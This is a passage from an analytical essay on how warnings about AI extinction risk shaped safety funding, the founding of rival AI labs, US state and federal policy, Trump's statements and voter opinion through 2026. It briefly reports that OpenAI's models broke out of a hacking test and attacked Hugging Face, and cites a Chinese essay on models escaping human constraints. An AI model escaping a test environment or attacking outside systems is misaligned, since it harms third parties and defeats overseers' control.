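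Investors respond to the prospect of a slowdown. Amodei published his call for slower development on Saturday 12 September 2026. Stocks slipped on Monday morning because slower building would reduce demand for chips and construction materials, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report. One morning's trading is limited evidence, and a proposal to build less would worry investors whether or not they believed in the danger.

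The clearest public resistance to AI spending was to data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on them in the November 2026 elections, and voters sided against the industry in nearly every one. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and their resistance had little to do with extinction. Public complaints about present harms now threaten AI investment more than warnings of extinction do.

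### Grants, institutes and rival laboratories

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 clearly led to some safety research. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute divided about $7 million, most of it from Musk's gift, among 37 projects. That December the University of Cambridge announced a £10 million centre to study the future of intelligence. In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

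The connection between publicity and funding is strongest for Musk, who gave his money to the organisers of the open letter days after it came out. It is less certain for the two university centres, because Cambridge already had a group working on extinction risks in 2012 and Russell was a well-known professor who might have found a donor anyway. The publicity probably made it easier to raise money, but nobody knows by how much.

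The same warnings also helped start OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book. In May he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. In December Altman, Musk and several others announced the company, with $1 billion in pledges. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

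Several founders who feared what might happen if other people built powerful AI responded by trying to build it themselves. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI, partly because he had influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

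Altman may have been teasing, and a race might well have begun without any warnings. DeepMind opened in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014, several months before *Superintelligence* appeared. By then large technology companies knew that neural networks could recognise images and speech, which gave them a commercial reason to compete. The warnings more plausibly affected who started the rival laboratories and how soon. Altman's email is good evidence of what motivated one founder, but it can't show that nobody else would have taken his place.

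OpenAI's pledges were about 140 times as large as the institute's first round of grants. Not all of that money should count against the warnings, because OpenAI and Anthropic have also done a large share of the safety research of the past ten years. The warnings therefore produced some benefit, whether or not they helped overall. They may have done more harm than good if these companies brought dangerous AI forward by many years, but they probably helped if Google and others would have reached the same point a year or two later, with fewer safety researchers.

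Some competitors now say they want to slow down. Altman supported Amodei's call in September 2026, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination. He and Musk had founded OpenAI on the assumption that nobody could stop AI development, and they hadn't tried to coordinate a slower pace.

### The same policies in either case

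The argument for calm comes from *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the National Science and Technology Council's White House report of 12 October 2016. Its claim that the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified applied only to the near and medium term, when the committee expected no general AI. According to the covering letter, machines are "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, but acknowledged in a footnote that experts' dates ranged from 2030 to centuries in the future.

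If dangerous AI almost certainly won't exist during the period in question, a government can do little about it yet except research. The claim therefore depended on the forecast and on which policies people were proposing. In 2016, even Bostrom and MIRI opposed broad regulation.

The reasoning is easier to check as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the fears are justified, *B* a policy's benefit if they are, *b* its benefit if they aren't, and *C* its cost. The policy is worth adopting when

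pB + (1 − p)b > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that research on computer security costs 1 and is worth 10 if the fears are justified and 3 if they aren't. It is worth doing either way. A halt to AI development might cost 100 and be worth 1,000 if the fears are justified but nothing if they aren't. That is worth doing only if the probability that the fears are justified is above 10%. An official who puts that probability at 1% and another who puts it at 20% can therefore agree about the research but will disagree about the halt.

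| Policy | If the fears are justified | If they are unfounded | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on security, privacy and safety | Makes a catastrophe less likely | Prevents ordinary break-ins, leaks and accidents | The White House recommended it in 2016 |
| Mandatory safety frameworks | Outsiders can see how a company plans to handle dangerous models | Mostly extra paperwork | California's SB 53 requires them; New York's RAISE Act will from January 2027 |
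| Incident reports | A small failure can warn people about a larger one | Other companies can fix the same security hole | California allows 15 days; New York will allow 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Someone independent checks claims on which many lives may depend | Added costs and delays, with less to find | Illinois's SB 315 requires them from 2028; the White House accord asks for them now |
| A halt to development | Gives researchers time they may badly need | Delays medicines and economic growth for nothing | None of these laws, nor the accord, requires one |

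The case for requiring incident reports depends less on what people believe about superintelligence than the case for the other legal requirements does. A company that has been hacked wants to know how the intruder got in, whatever its beliefs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

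Audits and safety frameworks are harder to justify to someone who is sure the fears are unfounded, though they can still uncover ordinary security problems. So far, lawmakers have limited the requirements to a few large companies and kept the penalties small. New York's requirements apply to frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A company just above the threshold takes in that much in less than a day. California's law, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers. Illinois has a similar law and is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

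Audits under the White House accord start sooner than those under these state laws. President Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026, but its promises originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that, by the end of the month, each company would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January.

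The accord is voluntary, however. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. An auditor who depends on the company for future work also has a reason to be lenient. Such an agreement is attractive to a government that hasn't decided whether the fears are justified, because it is easy to abandon. It is least useful in the situation that worried people have in mind, when a company racing its competitors finds a danger that would be very expensive to fix.

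The White House was right about research, and its claim covered most of what people were asking for in 2016, but not the choices governments face now. Ten years into the 20-year period in the covering letter, leading developers are asking for a slower pace, and an official who has to answer them needs an estimate of *p*. The report's advice to build capacity by dealing with present risks applies better today, because inspectors who can investigate an AI break-in will be useful if a worse one follows.

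Some voters also reason much as the committee did. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, played scripts about AI to liberal and conservative focus groups in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. These included government tests of AI systems, incident reports, a switch for turning AI off in a crisis and tighter export controls on chips. The six did not include a halt to development. Focus groups are too small to represent the country, but the result suggests that a politician can win support for many safety measures without first convincing people that AI might kill everyone.

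### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump's public position changed several times within a few months. On 13 September 2026 he warned against slowing AI down but was "not against some guardrails", according to the headline of *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026). The next day he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how he put the fears in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, had already blamed the fears on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

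Trump signed the accord 15 days after the "hoax" post. On 4 October, he announced a task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Within two weeks it was telling laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" in an interview covered by Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) on 9 November. But ten days later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

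Trump's position therefore changed less than the word "hoax" suggests. He accepted some guardrails the day before the post and still rejected strict regulation two months after it. The administration's actions changed more than his statements. It had no accord or task force in mid-September, but by December it had dates for audits.

Official language changed in China too. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. That month China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen,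 Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that most American adults already thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, after candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The publication *Transformer* judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such law would still need Trump's signature.

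### Warnings, incidents and capabilities

Public warnings can't be the whole explanation for these changes, because people had been issuing them since 2014. Trippenbach and colleagues examined online searches after the best-known warnings. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Search data are a crude measure of interest, but news of his death seems to have raised public interest in regulation more than several years of warnings about human extinction did.

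In July, Engagious's focus group script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who build AI, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August more details of the attack on Hugging Face had come out, so Engagious replaced that argument with an account of the attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers they might have dismissed as fearmongering now seemed plausible.

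This fits the idea that incidents persuade people when warnings don't. But the firm had no control group, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For instance, it dropped an unconvincing argument that AI makes people stupid and acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction. It was also looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. The August participants heard about the attack from a script that also explained why it mattered, so they were responding to both an incident and a warning.

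The attack on Hugging Face can't explain all of the policy changes either, because several came before it. California's law took effect six months earlier, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Trump issued a fuller executive order on AI in June 2026, the month before the attack. Eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the president was still calling the danger a hoax, apparently provoked by the executives' new warnings. In the short run, those warnings produced a backlash from the official whose cooperation the executives most needed.

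More capable AI is the most likely underlying cause. It made the attack possible, since no AI model in 2016 could have planned and carried out such a break-in by itself. It also gave Amodei and Altman something specific to warn about, and brought chatbots to people who would never have read Bostrom. But the three explanations are hard to separate when new abilities lead to incidents, warnings and laws within the same few months, because the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed.

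Trump also had political reasons to change course. AI had become a liability for his party before the November elections, and the interview in which he expressed openness to working with Democrats on safeguards came out after they had won Congress. Modest evidence suggests that a real incident persuades more ordinary voters than an expert's authority does. For governments, the evidence supports only the conclusion that neither the warnings nor the July attack alone was enough to produce the changes of 2025 and 2026.
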